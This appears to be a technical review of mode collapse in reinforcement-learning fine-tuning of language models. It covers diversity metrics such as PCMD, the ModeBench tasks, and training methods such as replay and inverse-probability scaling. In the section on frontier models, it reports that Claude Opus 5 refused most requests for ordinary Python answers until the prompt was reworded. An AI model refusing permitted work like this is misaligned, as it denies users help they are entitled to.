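*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) argues that no quality metric applied to one output at a time can detect mode collapse, because the collapsed outputs are themselves good. Bajaj calls a measurement blind to a failure if its values look the same as those of a healthy system, and she proposes a separate test of output diversity. Her argument is conceptual and includes no new experiment on collapse. As an example, she cites a study of AI agents in which accuracy stayed between 86% and 88% over five evaluation periods while output diversity fell by a factor of 6.5.

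The four travelling salesman policies support her conclusion about variety, and they show that the limit applies to best-of-k quality as well as to averages. For independent samples, best-of-k quality depends only on the distribution of single-answer scores. The policy with one mediocre tour and the policy with a thousand mediocre tours have the same distribution, because every answer scores 0.5. Researchers can't tell the two apart from scores alone, however many samples they take, unless they also look at which tour each sample contains.

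Bajaj's premise that collapsed outputs are good doesn't hold for every optimisation problem, since a policy can collapse onto a long tour. QR will then be low, but caution, missing skill or an even spread over mediocre solutions can give the same value, so a low QR shows poor quality but not its cause. Together, SR and QR can distinguish broken rules from poor solutions. They can also show which of two models gives better answers, if researchers test both on the same instances.

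To show that training made better solutions rarer, researchers need to know what the model could find before training. They could draw the same large number of samples from the base and trained models, then compare the best valid answers on each instance. If the base model's best answers are better, training has made good solutions harder to find. If they are no better even with thousands of samples, the low QR more likely reflects missing skill. The base model's answers are often invalid, so the test would need far more than 16 samples per instance. Li and colleagues' sampling curves compare GRPO with DMPO, but don't compare either with the base model.

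## How can distinct solutions be counted, and what should a training run report?

d'Aliberti and colleagues count distinct solutions with ModeBench, a benchmark whose checking program returns either a failure or a label for the answer's mode.

### The five tasks in ModeBench

ModeBench has five tasks, each with five difficulty levels. Each level has 384 training problems and 128 test problems. The last column gives the average number of known modes per test problem at the easiest level, with the range in brackets. For some tasks, the checker may accept modes that aren't among the known ones.

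| Task | What the model writes | What identifies a mode | Known modes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph colouring | Colours for the blank vertices | The completed colouring | 6.3 (4–12) |
| Countdown | An arithmetic expression | The calculation, ignoring the order within sums and products | 4.5 (2–8) |
| Python factors | A one-line function | The values it returns for four inputs | 229 (16–1,512) |
| MathIR | Steps for solving an equation | The sequence of equations the steps produce | 5 |
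| PantryPlan | A choice of ingredients | The set of ingredients | 18 (8–40) |

One graph-colouring prompt gives a graph with six vertices and edges 1–2, 1–3, 3–5, 3–6, 4–6 and 5–6. Vertices 1 and 6 already have colour 2, and vertex 4 has colour 1. The model must colour vertices 2, 3 and 5 with colours 1 to 3 so that no edge joins two vertices of the same colour, and reply with three digits and no explanation. Each uncoloured vertex is joined to vertex 1 or 6, so none can have colour 2, and vertices 3 and 5 must differ because they are joined to each other. That leaves four valid answers, 113, 131, 313 and 331, which all earn a reward of 1.

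In MathIR, the model picks steps from a list. To solve x/2 − 9 = −1, it can add 9 to both sides and then double them, or double both sides first and then add 18. Both routes give x = 16, but they are two different modes because the equations in between differ.

All five tasks call for only the answer. The models that d'Aliberti and colleagues trained wrote at most 512 tokens, and only 8 in PantryPlan, so the training results may not apply to models that reason at length before answering.

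### Why counts of distinct answers rise with accuracy

The simplest measure of variety is distinct@k, the expected number of different correct solutions among k samples. Let P be the probability that an answer is correct, and q_c the share of that probability that belongs to mode c. One sample contains mode c with probability P q_c, so

distinct@k = Σ_c [1 − (1 − P q_c)^k].

P appears in every term, so a more accurate model gets a higher count even if it splits its correct answers among the solutions in the same proportions as before. The table applies the formula to the puzzle with four valid answers.

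| Policy | P | Shares of the four answers | distinct@8 | Chance that two correct answers differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 25% each | 0.73 | 75% |
| More accurate, same shares | 90% | 25% each | 3.48 | 75% |
| More accurate, collapsed | 95% | 97%, 1%, 1%, 1% | 1.22 | 6% |

The collapsed policy has a higher distinct@8 than the untrained one because the untrained policy seldom gets any answer right.

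Subtracting pass@k from distinct@k gives the number of distinct solutions beyond the first. This difference still depends on accuracy, but it can show losses that distinct@k alone does not. When d'Aliberti and colleagues trained three models with GRPO and Dr.GRPO, the number of these additional solutions in eight samples fell by 98–99% in the smallest model and by 42–72% in the other two. In some of these comparisons, distinct@8 still rose because the models solved more problems.

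### Pairwise correct-mode diversity

The last column of the table is the measure that d'Aliberti and colleagues propose, pairwise correct-mode diversity (PCMD):

PCMD = 1 − Σ_c q_c².

Two correct answers both belong to mode c with probability q_c², so the sum is the probability that they share a mode. PCMD doesn't contain P. It is 0 if all correct answers belong to one mode and 1 − 1/m if they are split equally among m modes.

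Researchers have to estimate PCMD from samples. Suppose eight correct answers include six copies of one solution and one copy each of two others. Eight answers form 28 pairs, and 15 of these consist of two copies of the common solution. The other 13 pairs differ, so the estimate is 13/28 ≈ 0.46. In general, if n correct answers include n_m in mode m,

PCMD estimate = 1 − Σ_m n_m(n_m − 1) / [n(n − 1)].

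Here the pair-counting estimate is 1 − 30/56, or about 0.46. Substituting the observed shares of 6/8, 1/8 and 1/8 into the definition gives 0.41. Estimates made this way are too low on average because they also pair each answer with itself. The pair-counting estimate is unbiased when the samples are independent.

The formula 1/(1 − PCMD) converts PCMD into an effective number of modes. In the example, this is 56/30 ≈ 1.9, so the policy is about as varied as one that splits its correct answers evenly between two solutions. Yu and colleagues' effective number, based on entropy, gives more weight to rare modes. For the earlier policy that gives one colouring 90% of the time and five others 2% each, the entropy formula gives 1.6 and the PCMD formula 1.2.

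PCMD can therefore barely change when rare solutions disappear. If four of the five rare colourings disappear and the fifth takes over their combined 8%, PCMD falls only from 0.188 to 0.180. A list of the modes found in a large sample would reveal the loss.

PCMD and distinct@8 can also move in opposite directions in practice. D'Aliberti and colleagues compared answers from xAI's Grok 4.3 with written reasoning switched on and off. Switching it off lowered pass@8 from 100% to 86.5% and the average number of distinct solutions from 1.70 to 1.50, but raised PCMD from 0.15 to 0.36. The model solved fewer problems but repeated itself less on those it solved.

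### Which problems and modes to count

PCMD is undefined for a problem with fewer than two correct answers. d'Aliberti and colleagues average it over the remaining problems with equal weight. They treat an average as well supported only if it covers at least 30 problems, mark it as limited if it covers 5 to 29, and leave it out if it covers fewer than 5. A comparison between two trained models needs at least 20 eligible problems for each model.

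PCMD is undefined when none of a model's answers is correct, and shouldn't be read as zero. In one run of MaxRL on MathIR, a 7-billion-parameter model's pass@8 rose from 23% to 37% and then fell to zero. None of its 4,096 final answers was correct, so they have no PCMD.

The set of eligible problems can also change during training. Suppose a model divides its answers evenly between two solutions on easy problems (PCMD 0.5) and among ten on hard ones (0.9). If it first solves only the easy problems and later solves both kinds, its average PCMD rises even though its PCMD on the easy problems hasn't changed. Comparing two models only on problems eligible for both removes this effect.

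The estimate also depends on the rule for what counts as the same solution. In the example with six, one and one, a coarser rule might merge one of the rare solutions with the common one. The split would then be seven and one, and the estimate would fall from 0.46 to 0.25.

d'Aliberti and colleagues repeated some of their analyses with coarser rules, and Python was the most sensitive task. At the second difficulty level, the replay method from the same paper had found 0.43 more distinct solutions per eight answers than Dr.GRPO. When a divisor and its partner counted as one, the advantage shrank to 0.08.

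### PCMD before and after training

D'Aliberti and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on the easiest level of five tasks with GRPO, Dr.GRPO and MaxRL, using five random seeds each. PCMD fell in 14 of the 15 combinations of algorithm and task. These results aren't independent, because they share one model and the same five tasks, and the three algorithms push the policy in the same average direction in the softmax calculation.

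On the Python task, the untrained model solved 73 of the 128 test problems in more than one way. After Dr.GRPO training, that number was as low as 22. The model's accuracy rose during training, which on its own should have raised the number.

Before training, the smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, produced an average of 7.99 different strings in eight Python answers to a problem. By the end, all five of its Dr.GRPO runs gave the same string eight times for every problem.

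In a second test, d'Aliberti and colleagues drew 64 new answers to each graph-colouring and PantryPlan problem from three models. They compared PCMD only on problems with at least two correct answers both before and after training, so that changes in which problems qualified could not affect the result. Dr.GRPO lowered PCMD in all six combinations of model and task, and in each of the 30 runs. This is the paper's strongest evidence that training itself made the correct answers less diverse, though no model in this test had more than about 3 billion parameters.

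### Concentration in frontier models

d'Aliberti and colleagues also tested seven commercial and open models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, on the first three difficulty levels. On average, the models solved 99.1% of the problems, with a mean PCMD of 0.232. The most varied of the small models, with fewer than 2 billion parameters, solved only 27.3% but had a PCMD of 0.570.

The 99.1% can't include all the Python problems, because Claude Opus 5 refused 2,454 of the 3,072 requests for Python answers. When the request was worded differently, it refused three and was almost always correct. The averages depend on which problems they cover. DeepSeek V4 Pro's overall PCMD of 0.320 is higher than its value at any of the three levels, so the overall and per-level figures must come from different sets of problems. d'Aliberti and colleagues don't use these averages to rank the models.

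GPT-5.6 Sol's eight answers to each third-level graph-colouring problem, described earlier, contained 1.16 different colourings on average. About 95% of pairs of answers matched, compared with the 19% or so expected if answers were spread evenly over the valid colourings. On some tasks, larger samples revealed few additional solutions. In 512 answers per Python problem, the model found an average of 3.75 of about 222 possible solutions at the first level and 1.34 of about 355 at the third. In PantryPlan, it found between five and seven of the 16 or 17 known sets of ingredients and was still finding new ones when sampling ended.

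These figures don't show which stage of training concentrated the answers, because d'Aliberti and colleagues tested only released models. The prompt did contribute, since removing the hints from 16 MathIR problems per level raised the expected number of modes among eight correct answers from GPT-5.6 Sol by almost 0.9.

In *Many Solutions, One Answer*, Hou and Tang (2026) tested successive versions of Olmo 3 7B Think on puzzles that assign five values to five entities, with exclusions that leave two, four or six valid assignments. After supervised fine-tuning, the model's most common solution already made up 64% of its valid answers. This share rose 6 points after preference training, though the system prompt also changed, and RLVR made no clear difference. This agrees with Karouzos and colleagues' finding that supervised fine-tuning had already removed much of the variety in this line of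 models. A researcher who tested only the final version could wrongly blame RLVR for the lost variety.

The order in which a prompt presents a problem also affects which solution a model gives. Hou and Tang found that models often behave as if they fill in the most restricted entity first, try its values in the listed order and report the first complete solution. Reversing the listed order raised the newly favoured solution's share of answers by 42 to 49 percentage points. When they shuffled how the six-solution puzzles were presented between requests, Qwen3-1.7B's effective number of solutions rose from 2.5 to 4.6, while the share of valid answers fell only from 98.4% to 97.0%.

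When extra clues left only one possible solution, the three main models produced it 95–100% of the time on average, no matter how rarely they gave it without the clues. The clues also make the puzzle easier, so this doesn't prove that the models considered the rarer solutions on the original prompt. But it does mean that a low PCMD can reflect a strong preference for some solutions as well as a lost ability to produce others.

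### Solutions that no program can sort

Proofs, derivations and stories have no exact test for sameness, so researchers use approximate measures. Token-overlap measures count the words or short word sequences that texts share. Embedding measures use a second model to turn each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then calculate the distance between the lists. A model judge is a language model that groups the solutions by approach.

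*Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared such measures with human judgements on 80 pairs of correct mathematics solutions. Token-overlap and embedding measures made different methods look alike, because correct solutions to the same problem share much of their text, such as the restated conditions, whatever the method. The median overlap in words was 61%. Small changes in wording, such as writing y = mx + b as mx − y + b = 0, could also push two solutions that used the same method further apart on these measures than two that used different methods.

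The existing measures could usually distinguish sets of solutions with one approach from sets with two, but were much less reliable at distinguishing two approaches from three, or three from four. Such a measure may therefore detect a complete collapse but miss a partial one.

*Reasoning Path Divergence* (2025) reports a related problem with embeddings. Across 8,986 pairs of solutions, most distances between full texts fell between 0.00 and 0.04. Distances in such a narrow range could still rank the pairs correctly, but real differences are harder to tell from noise.

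The measures can even move in opposite directions. When Karouzos and colleagues tested the Think version of Olmo 3 on story writing, a measure of distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80 over post-training, while an embedding measure of variety fell from 0.54 to 0.20. *One Model, Many Modes* (2026), which also studied creative text, found a correlation of only 0.39 between judge scores and word-sequence scores for individual sets of ten responses. The word-sequence measure was already close to its maximum for sets that the judge rated 2 or 3 out of 5.

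The model judge did better in Lee and colleagues' test. It agreed with the human labels on 85% of pairs, while two human annotators agreed with each other on 80%. The judge differed from the label on only 2 of the 64 pairs where both annotators agreed, but on 10 of the 16 where they disagreed and the researchers had settled the label themselves. The judge is reliable on clear cases, and unclear ones may have no definite answer. In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026), human raters agreed less about variety than about quality.

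With this judge, Lee and colleagues counted the approaches in 16 correct solutions to each problem. Fixing the number of correct solutions stops the count from rising with accuracy. After GRPO, the average count fell from 2.30 to 1.79 in Qwen2.5-3B and from 1.96 to 1.76 in Qwen2.5-7B, although pass@32 rose in both.

Any of these measures becomes less trustworthy once training rewards it. Lee and colleagues tested a method that rewards varied wording. It preserved variety in the text, but the 3-billion-parameter model used only 1.52 approaches, fewer than with plain GRPO. When they used a model judge as the reward instead, the number of approaches fell by 18% when counted with that judge and by 38% when counted with a judge not used in training.

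You can't tell from any measure of spread whether a policy has replaced one set of solutions with another. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that the average number of routes in 16 answers to a question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after reinforcement learning. Yet 12.7% of the trained model's answers followed a route that was absent from the base model's answers to the same question. These routes may not be new, because a route that the base model uses 5% of the time is missing from 16 samples 44% of the time.

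### A procedure for optimisation tasks

On optimisation tasks, a program can compare solutions exactly, so researchers don't need a judge. They can measure validity, quality and variety from the same sampled answers.

The base model and every checkpoint should get the same instances, prompts, temperature and token limit. Hou and Tang found that prompt order can change which solution a model prefers, so all models should see each instance in the same fixed order or the same set of shuffled orders. In d'Aliberti and colleagues' tests, raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.5 cut the accuracy of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 from 97% to 21%, mainly because most answers reached the token limit.

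*VLM Fine-Tuning for End-to-End Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) follows part of this procedure. It reports the share of valid answers separately from the average gap among valid ones, and also reports the best of eight samples. But its single answers come from greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, while its eight samples come from random decoding. The difference between the two results therefore reflects both the extra samples and the change in decoding.

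The number of samples per instance should depend on how often the base model succeeds. PCMD requires at least two valid answers per instance. If the model gives a valid answer 5% of the time, 16 samples include at least two valid answers on only 19% of instances, while 64 samples do so on 84%.

The report on a training run should have a separate row for each task, listing the success rate and the quality of the valid solutions. It should also compare quality on the instances that both models solved.

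Best-of-k quality can be calculated from all the samples by averaging the best ratio in every possible group of k answers. Suppose four answers to one instance have ratios of 0, 0.4, 0.625 and 0.909. Of the six possible pairs, three have 0.909 as their best ratio, two have 0.625 and one has 0.4. The best-of-2 quality is therefore (3 × 0.909 + 2 × 0.625 + 0.4)/6 ≈ 0.73.

Before calculating PCMD, a program should rewrite each valid solution in a standard form. A tour of 50 cities can be written in 100 ways, because it can start at any city and run in either direction. Suppose a policy always gives the same tour but chooses among these 100 ways at random. Its PCMD would be 0.99 if the program compared the raw text, but 0 if the program first rewrote every tour to start at city 1 and go next to that city's lower-numbered neighbour. The program can standardise colourings by renaming the colours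 in order of appearance, and cliques and covers by sorting their vertices.

PCMD over all valid tours should fall when a model learns to avoid long ones. To distinguish that improvement from a loss of useful alternatives, researchers can also calculate PCMD over only the solutions close to the best known value, for example those within 5% of it.

On tasks with very many solutions, PCMD may stay close to 1 even after a large loss of diversity. A policy that uses 10,000 tours equally has a PCMD of 0.9999, and one that uses 100 has 0.99. Sixteen valid answers to each of 100 instances form 12,000 pairs, which would contain about one match for the first policy and 120 for the second. The effective number of modes shows this difference more clearly, and the number of matching pairs indicates how precise that estimate is.

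Every training run should be repeated with several random seeds. In d'Aliberti and colleagues' Python task, two runs with the same settings ended with pass@8 of 17% and 100%. In 18 other runs, most with different settings, pass@8 ended near 17%. Two methods can be compared by running both with the same five seeds. If one method beats the other by 5, 1, 6, 3 and 5 points, its average lead is 4 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.5 to 6.5 points.

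The table shows how to interpret the possible changes from the base model to a trained one when the success rate has risen, as it usually does under RLVR. Quality is measured on instances that both models solved, and PCMD on instances where each model gave at least two valid answers. "Falls" means a drop larger than the variation between seeds.

| Quality among valid solutions | Best-of-k quality | PCMD | Most likely reading |
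|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | Doesn't fall | The model finds better solutions and keeps its variety. |
| Rises | Rises | Falls | The model uses fewer, better solutions. This is the aim if one solution is best, but a loss if several are equally good. |
| Rises | Falls | Falls | The model has settled on solutions better than its old average but worse than its old best. This is the clearest sign of collapse before the search was finished. |
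| Rises | Falls | Doesn't fall | The model has dropped its best solutions along with its worst, but still varies the rest. |
| Doesn't rise | Rises | Doesn't fall | More answers are valid, or their quality varies more, so repeated sampling helps. |
| Doesn't rise | Rises | Falls | More answers are valid, but they repeat a smaller set of solutions. |
| Doesn't rise | Falls | Falls | The model repeats mediocre solutions, through collapse or caution. Comparing them with a trivial valid answer helps to tell which. |
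| Doesn't rise | Falls | Doesn't fall | The model gives varied but poor solutions, which suggests caution or missing skill and not mode collapse. |

If best-of-k quality stays level, the first two columns aren't enough to tell whether the model lost any good solutions during training, but a larger k may make this clear. If the success rate falls, best-of-k quality may drop only because fewer of the k answers are valid. Comparing the best of the same number of valid answers from each model removes that effect.

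## What keeps several solutions in use during training?

A training method can interrupt the loop in which common solutions become more common. It can store solutions so the model doesn't have to find them again, or give less weight to prompts or solutions that already do well. It can also keep the model close to its starting point or change how the model samples.

### Rehearsing stored solutions

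The replay method of d'Aliberti and colleagues keeps a store of up to 16 solution modes for each training prompt. When a correct mode first appears among the rollouts, the program saves one example of it and ignores later copies. At each update, the program also picks one prompt's store in a fixed rotation and minimises

L = −(1/|B|) Σ_c log π(e_c) / |e_c|,

where B is the set of stored modes, e_c is the saved example of mode c, and |e_c| is its length in tokens. A solution that the model found once therefore counts as much as one it found a thousand times. Adding this loss to Dr.GRPO gives Re:Dr, and adding it to MaxRL gives Re:Max.

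In the softmax calculation, replay pushes the logit of a stored mode in proportion to 1/k − p, where k is the number of stored modes and p is the mode's probability. With four stored modes, a mode with 1% probability gets a push of +0.24, and one with 90% gets −0.65. Unlike the reward's push, this push doesn't fade as a mode becomes rare. d'Aliberti and colleagues prove that a fixed store keeps every stored mode's probability above some positive level, although that level may be tiny.

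Replay applies a push of −p to correct solutions outside the store, so they slowly lose probability once the push from the reward has faded. Replay can't preserve a solution that the model never samples, and no new solutions can be added once the store is full. This could matter in the Python task, where problems can have hundreds of modes.

The table gives the gains from adding replay on the easiest level of ModeBench. The runs with and without replay used the same prompts and the same number of fresh rollouts and updates, with five seeds in almost every case.

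| Model | Re:Dr over Dr.GRPO, pass@8 | Re:Dr over Dr.GRPO, PCMD | Re:Max over MaxRL, pass@8 | Re:Max over MaxRL, PCMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | +33.7 points | +0.29 | +30.7 points | +0.30 |
| Falcon3-1B | +44.2 points | +0.27 | +13.3 points | +0.05 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | +27.9 points | +0.13 | +15.4 points | +0.09 |

On Qwen2.5-0.5B, Re:Max raised pass@8 by 90% relative to Dr.GRPO and produced 1.9 times as many effective modes. The gain in variety was uneven across tasks. Re:Dr's PCMD converts to about 3.5 effective modes in graph colouring, 2.2 in Countdown and 1.9 in PantryPlan, but only 1.1 in Python and 1.0 in MathIR. In MathIR, replay made the model much more successful but left it with practically one solution per problem.

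### Which part of replay does the work

d'Aliberti and colleagues also trained the 0.5-billion-parameter model with two simpler kinds of replay. One stores only the first solution found for each prompt. The other, a version of an existing method called RLEP, replays past successes as often as they occurred.

| Training | pass@8 | PCMD |
|---|---|---|
| Dr.GRPO | 44.4% | 0.004 |
| Dr.GRPO with RLEP replay | 58.3% | 0.133 |
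| Dr.GRPO with one stored solution per prompt | 70.7% | 0.218 |
| Re:Dr | 79.6% | 0.372 |

Storing a single solution accounts for three quarters of the gain in pass@8 and 58% of the gain in PCMD, so a large part of the benefit comes from storing any success. It is less clear why rehearsing one solution increases variety. The stored solution is whichever one the model found first, so the examples may differ enough between prompts to stop the model from settling on one pattern.

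A separate comparison isolates the effect of equal weighting by testing Re:Dr against a variant that keeps its store but weights each mode by how often it appears in fresh rollouts. Equal weighting gave 0.32 more distinct solutions per eight answers, not counting the first solution. It raised pass@8 by 1.0 point on average, but the 95% interval runs from −11.9 to +13.9, so equal weighting could still reduce correctness substantially.

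Replay also had an advantage because plain Dr.GRPO often had no learning signal. In Python, only 1.5% of Dr.GRPO's groups contained both right and wrong answers, whereas replay supplies a signal at every update once a store has an entry. But replay still helped across the six combinations of model and task where Dr.GRPO started with some success and at least 10% of groups were mixed, raising pass@8 by 24.7 points and PCMD by 0.136. Tuning Dr.GRPO's settings for correctness raised its PCMD to only 0.054 in graph colouring and 0.091 in PantryPlan, and Re:Dr's PCMD was still higher by 0.709 and 0.473 respectively.

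The extra cost was small. In the 0.5-billion-parameter runs, replay increased the time spent on updates by 2.4%.

### Replay on larger models and other tasks

At 7 billion parameters, d'Aliberti and colleagues compared MaxRL and Re:Max on four tasks, with one seed each.

| Task | pass@8, MaxRL | pass@8, Re:Max | PCMD, MaxRL | PCMD, Re:Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 63.1% | 80.5% | 0.001 | 0.138 |
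| Graph colouring | 39.6% | 81.8% | 0.055 | 0.353 |
| MathIR | 0% | 74.4% | undefined | 0.017 |
| PantryPlan | 76.0% | 77.9% | 0.384 | 0.348 |

Much of the difference arises because MaxRL got worse during training. In graph colouring, its pass@8 reached about 70% before falling to 40%. In PantryPlan, the untrained model had already scored 88%. Both methods made it worse, and replay preserved no extra variety.

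On ordinary mathematics benchmarks, the answer key lists only one correct outcome, so each store holds a single solution. Replay still helped Dr.GRPO. On AMC23, pass@32 was 87.5% for the base model and 76.7% after Dr.GRPO. It was 85.0% after Re:Dr and also after MaxRL alone, and adding replay to MaxRL made no difference. In a test that trained on only eight human-written programming problems, replay raised the share of correct rollouts during training by 1.4 points.

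Extra solutions can be useful when an option becomes unavailable. d'Aliberti and colleagues removed one option from each problem, such as an ingredient or a colour, and checked whether any of four previously correct answers was still valid. Re:Dr's answers passed this test more often than Dr.GRPO's, by 19.7 percentage points in graph colouring, 7.7 to 9.8 points in Countdown, Python and PantryPlan, and 0.1 points in MathIR. Re:Max's gain over MaxRL in Countdown was also only 0.1 points.

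### Spending less effort on solved prompts

Pass@k training rewards the model when at least one of k answers is correct. Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2025), in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*, write its gradient as the ordinary gradient of P multiplied by the factor from the overtraining analysis,

k(1 − P)^(k−1).

The multiplier is k times the probability that the other k − 1 answers all fail. At k = 8, it is 3.8 for a prompt that the model solves 10% of the time, 0.06 at 50%, and less than a millionth at 90%. Training therefore shifts to harder prompts once the model is likely to solve the easier ones within a few attempts.

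F-GRPO, the method of Plyusov and colleagues, does something similar by multiplying every GRPO advantage in a group by

(1 − X/N)^γ,

where X of the N rollouts are correct and γ sets the strength. A third method, from ByteDance Seed, adjusts GRPO's advantages to favour pass@k. The formulas imply very different priorities for a prompt with a 1/8 success rate and one with a 7/8 success rate.

| Method | Weight of the harder prompt relative to the easier one |
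|---|---|
| GRPO | 1 |
| F-GRPO with γ = 1 | 7 |
| ByteDance Seed's method, k = 4 | 11 |
| Direct pass@k training, k = 4 | 343 |

Thrampoulidis and colleagues show that such adjustments amount to maximising a different function of the success rate P. GRPO without clipping in effect maximises 2 arcsin(√P). Multiplying its updates by the failure rate, as F-GRPO does at γ = 1, changes this to arcsin(√P) + √(P(1 − P)). Raising P from 90% to 100% increases the first function by 0.64 and the second by 0.02. Thrampoulidis and colleagues interpret the added term as encouraging the model to keep some probability on wrong answers and so explore other solutions. But the second function is still highest at P = 100%, so the added term only weakens the incentive to reach it.

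None of these functions depends on which correct answer the model gives. On a single prompt in the softmax calculation, all of these methods follow the same average path as GRPO at different speeds. They can preserve solutions by slowing down before the model narrows to fewer of them late in training, but this narrowing is unavoidable if the model has to be right nearly every time.

Slowing training down may be enough to keep more problems solvable. With eight rollouts per prompt on Qwen2.5-7B, Plyusov and colleagues report that F-GRPO raised average pass@256 on mathematics from 64.1% to 70.3%, about what plain GRPO reached with 32 rollouts. Applying the same weighting to two related algorithms raised it from 69.3% to 72.5% with DAPO and from 73.2% to 76.8% with CISPO. *Optimizing Language Models for Inference Time Objectives using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports significant pass@k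 gains on code generation from training directly for pass@k. Pass@k measures how many problems a model solves, not how many different solutions it finds for each one.

### Giving rarer correct answers a larger reward

Other methods distinguish between correct answers. Inverse-probability scaling, from *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, divides an outcome's reward by its probability. The IPS-GRPO algorithm estimates that probability as the fraction of sampled responses in the group that reach that outcome.

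Suppose a group of eight answers has three copies of solution A, one copy of solution B and four wrong answers. IPS-GRPO gives each copy of A a reward of 1/(3/8) ≈ 2.67 and B a reward of 1/(1/8) = 8. The group's mean reward is 2, so the three copies of A total 2 above the mean and B is 6 above it. With ordinary rewards, A's total above the mean would be three times B's instead of a third of it. IPS-GRPO also learns from a group with seven copies of A and one of B, while GRPO gets no signal from it because all eight answers earn the same reward.

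In theory, training with IPS-GRPO brings each solution's probability into proportion with its reward, so equally good solutions become equally likely. The study tested this on grids with several equally rewarded regions by measuring the distance between the trained policy's distribution and the reward-proportional target. This distance was 89% smaller with IPS-GRPO than with GRPO in two dimensions, but only 29% smaller in four. The study also reports less collapse on reasoning and molecule-design tasks.

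The estimate only works if solutions repeat within a group. If eight rollouts contain eight different tours, each tour has a share of 1/8, so GRPO's normalisation cancels the scaling. The update also doesn't directly reinforce solutions missing from the group.

Lochab and colleagues' method, Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization (UCPO), keeps the total advantage of the correct answers unchanged but shifts more of it to the underrepresented ones. It aims for a policy that gives only correct answers, all equally often. They prove that this policy is the safest if some correct answers may later become unusable. For example, if a policy gives six colourings equally often, losing any one leaves 5/6 of the probability, whereas a policy that gives one colouring 90% of the time is left with 10% if that colouring is lost.

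They also claim that this uniform policy is the exact optimum of reward plus a small enough entropy bonus. The Boltzmann formula contradicts this, because it always gives wrong answers some probability. With a bonus weight of 0.1, each wrong answer is e^(−10) times as likely as a correct one. The ring puzzle's 21 wrong colourings would together get only 0.016% of the probability, but in a problem with six correct answers and a million wrong ones, the wrong answers would get 88%. This is a good reason to spread probability only among the correct answers, as UCPO does.

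Lochab and colleagues report results for three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. In the best cases, pass@64 on AIME24 rose by 10 points, or three problems, and the equations in correct solutions were 45% more varied.

*Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) gives a bonus for outcomes, such as final answers, that the model has rarely produced. Its historical version counts outcomes over all of training and shrinks the bonus as the count grows, following the upper-confidence-bound rule from classical reinforcement learning. Its batch version compares answers sampled together, which is closer to what a user needs when asking for several at once. The study reports higher pass@k at every k tested. The method needs a manageable set of possible outcomes. On a mathematics problem with one right answer, a bonus for new final answers also doesn't distinguish between correct derivations.

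### Staying close to the base model

A KL penalty counteracts mode collapse by pulling the policy back towards the base model. d'Aliberti and colleagues tried six penalty weights, from β = 0.001 to 0.3, with Dr.GRPO on Qwen2.5-0.5B. The results at β = 0.3 depended heavily on the task.

| Task and method | pass@8 | PCMD |
|---|---|---|
| PantryPlan, KL penalty | 82.5% | 0.931 |
| PantryPlan, Re:Dr | 79.7% | 0.557 |
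| MathIR, KL penalty | 20.7% | 0.099 |
| MathIR, Re:Dr | 81.6% | 0.039 |

In PantryPlan, the base model already had a PCMD of 0.91, so staying close to it preserved a wide choice of solutions. In MathIR, the KL penalty preserved slightly more variety than replay but left most problems unsolved. The formula for the best policy under this penalty helps explain why. At β = 0.3, that policy's odds of a correct answer are e^(1/0.3) ≈ 28 times the base model's. A base model that is right 10% of the time would rise to 76%, but one that is right 0.1% of the time would rise only to 2.7%, which gives a pass@8 of about 20%.

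A KL penalty therefore works best when the base model is already fairly accurate and varied. The penalty did better than replay in both Python and PantryPlan. However, on average across the three tasks where the researchers could measure the untrained model's PCMD, using a penalty to match replay's variety reduced correctness.

### Changing how the model samples

Raising the sampling temperature is the simplest remedy, because it needs no further training. A temperature of 2 takes the square root of the odds between two tokens, so odds of 10,000 to 1 become 100 to 1. But it also makes unlikely tokens more likely throughout the answer, including where only one token is correct.

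d'Aliberti and colleagues sampled their Dr.GRPO models at six temperatures from 0.5 to 2. In the four tasks where they could measure PCMD, it never exceeded 0.021. Re:Dr at temperature 1 reached 0.562 in graph colouring and 0.485 in Countdown.

Temperature had a larger effect on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was tested with written reasoning switched off. Raising it from 0 to 2 increased pass@8 from 65.6% to 79.4% and the average number of distinct solutions in eight answers from 0.67 to 1.15, but lowered the share of correct answers from 62.1% to 55.9%.

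Other methods protect unlikely tokens during training. GRPO's usual limit lets a token's probability rise by about 20% before the incentive to raise it further disappears. A token at 1% can reach only about 1.2%, while one at 90% has almost no restriction. ProRL loosened this limit. ClipCov limits updates to the tokens that contribute most to the fall in entropy. In tests by Li and colleagues, ClipCov's quality ratio on picture problems was almost the same as GRPO's, and its valid solutions to text problems were no better than GRPO's on average.

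Different models often prefer different solutions, so users can also combine models. d'Aliberti and colleagues compared eight answers from one commercial or open model with a mixture of four answers from each of two. For all 21 pairs of models, the mixture contained 0.12 to 0.27 more distinct solutions than the two models' average, but only ten mixtures contained more than the better of the two models.

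Puri and colleagues train a model to give several answers in one response. Later answers can then depend on earlier ones, and the reward can depend on the whole list. Such a model could write the same list of six colourings every time and still give the user all six. Its entropy would be zero, as would a PCMD based only on the first answer in each list. A fair test would therefore need to count the solutions within each response.

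### How the methods compare on the same tasks

The broadest comparison uses Qwen2.5-0.5B on the five ModeBench tasks. Besides UCPO and replay, d'Aliberti and colleagues tested GAPO, which favours modes rare within the group, and SetPO, which rewards each answer for what it adds to the group's variety. Re:Max raised average PCMD by 0.32 over Dr.GRPO, GAPO by 0.23 and SetPO by 0.07. UCPO and a bonus for rare modes each raised it by at most 0.02.

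GAPO's gains came mostly in two tasks. It added 0.65 in PantryPlan, more than any other method compared, and 0.34 in Countdown. SetPO's clearest gain in variety was also in PantryPlan, but it raised pass@8 in Python from 33.8% to 83.4%. Replay's gains were more consistent. Across the three model sizes, Re:Dr raised PCMD in all 14 measurable combinations of model and task, and Re:Max raised it in 14 of 15.

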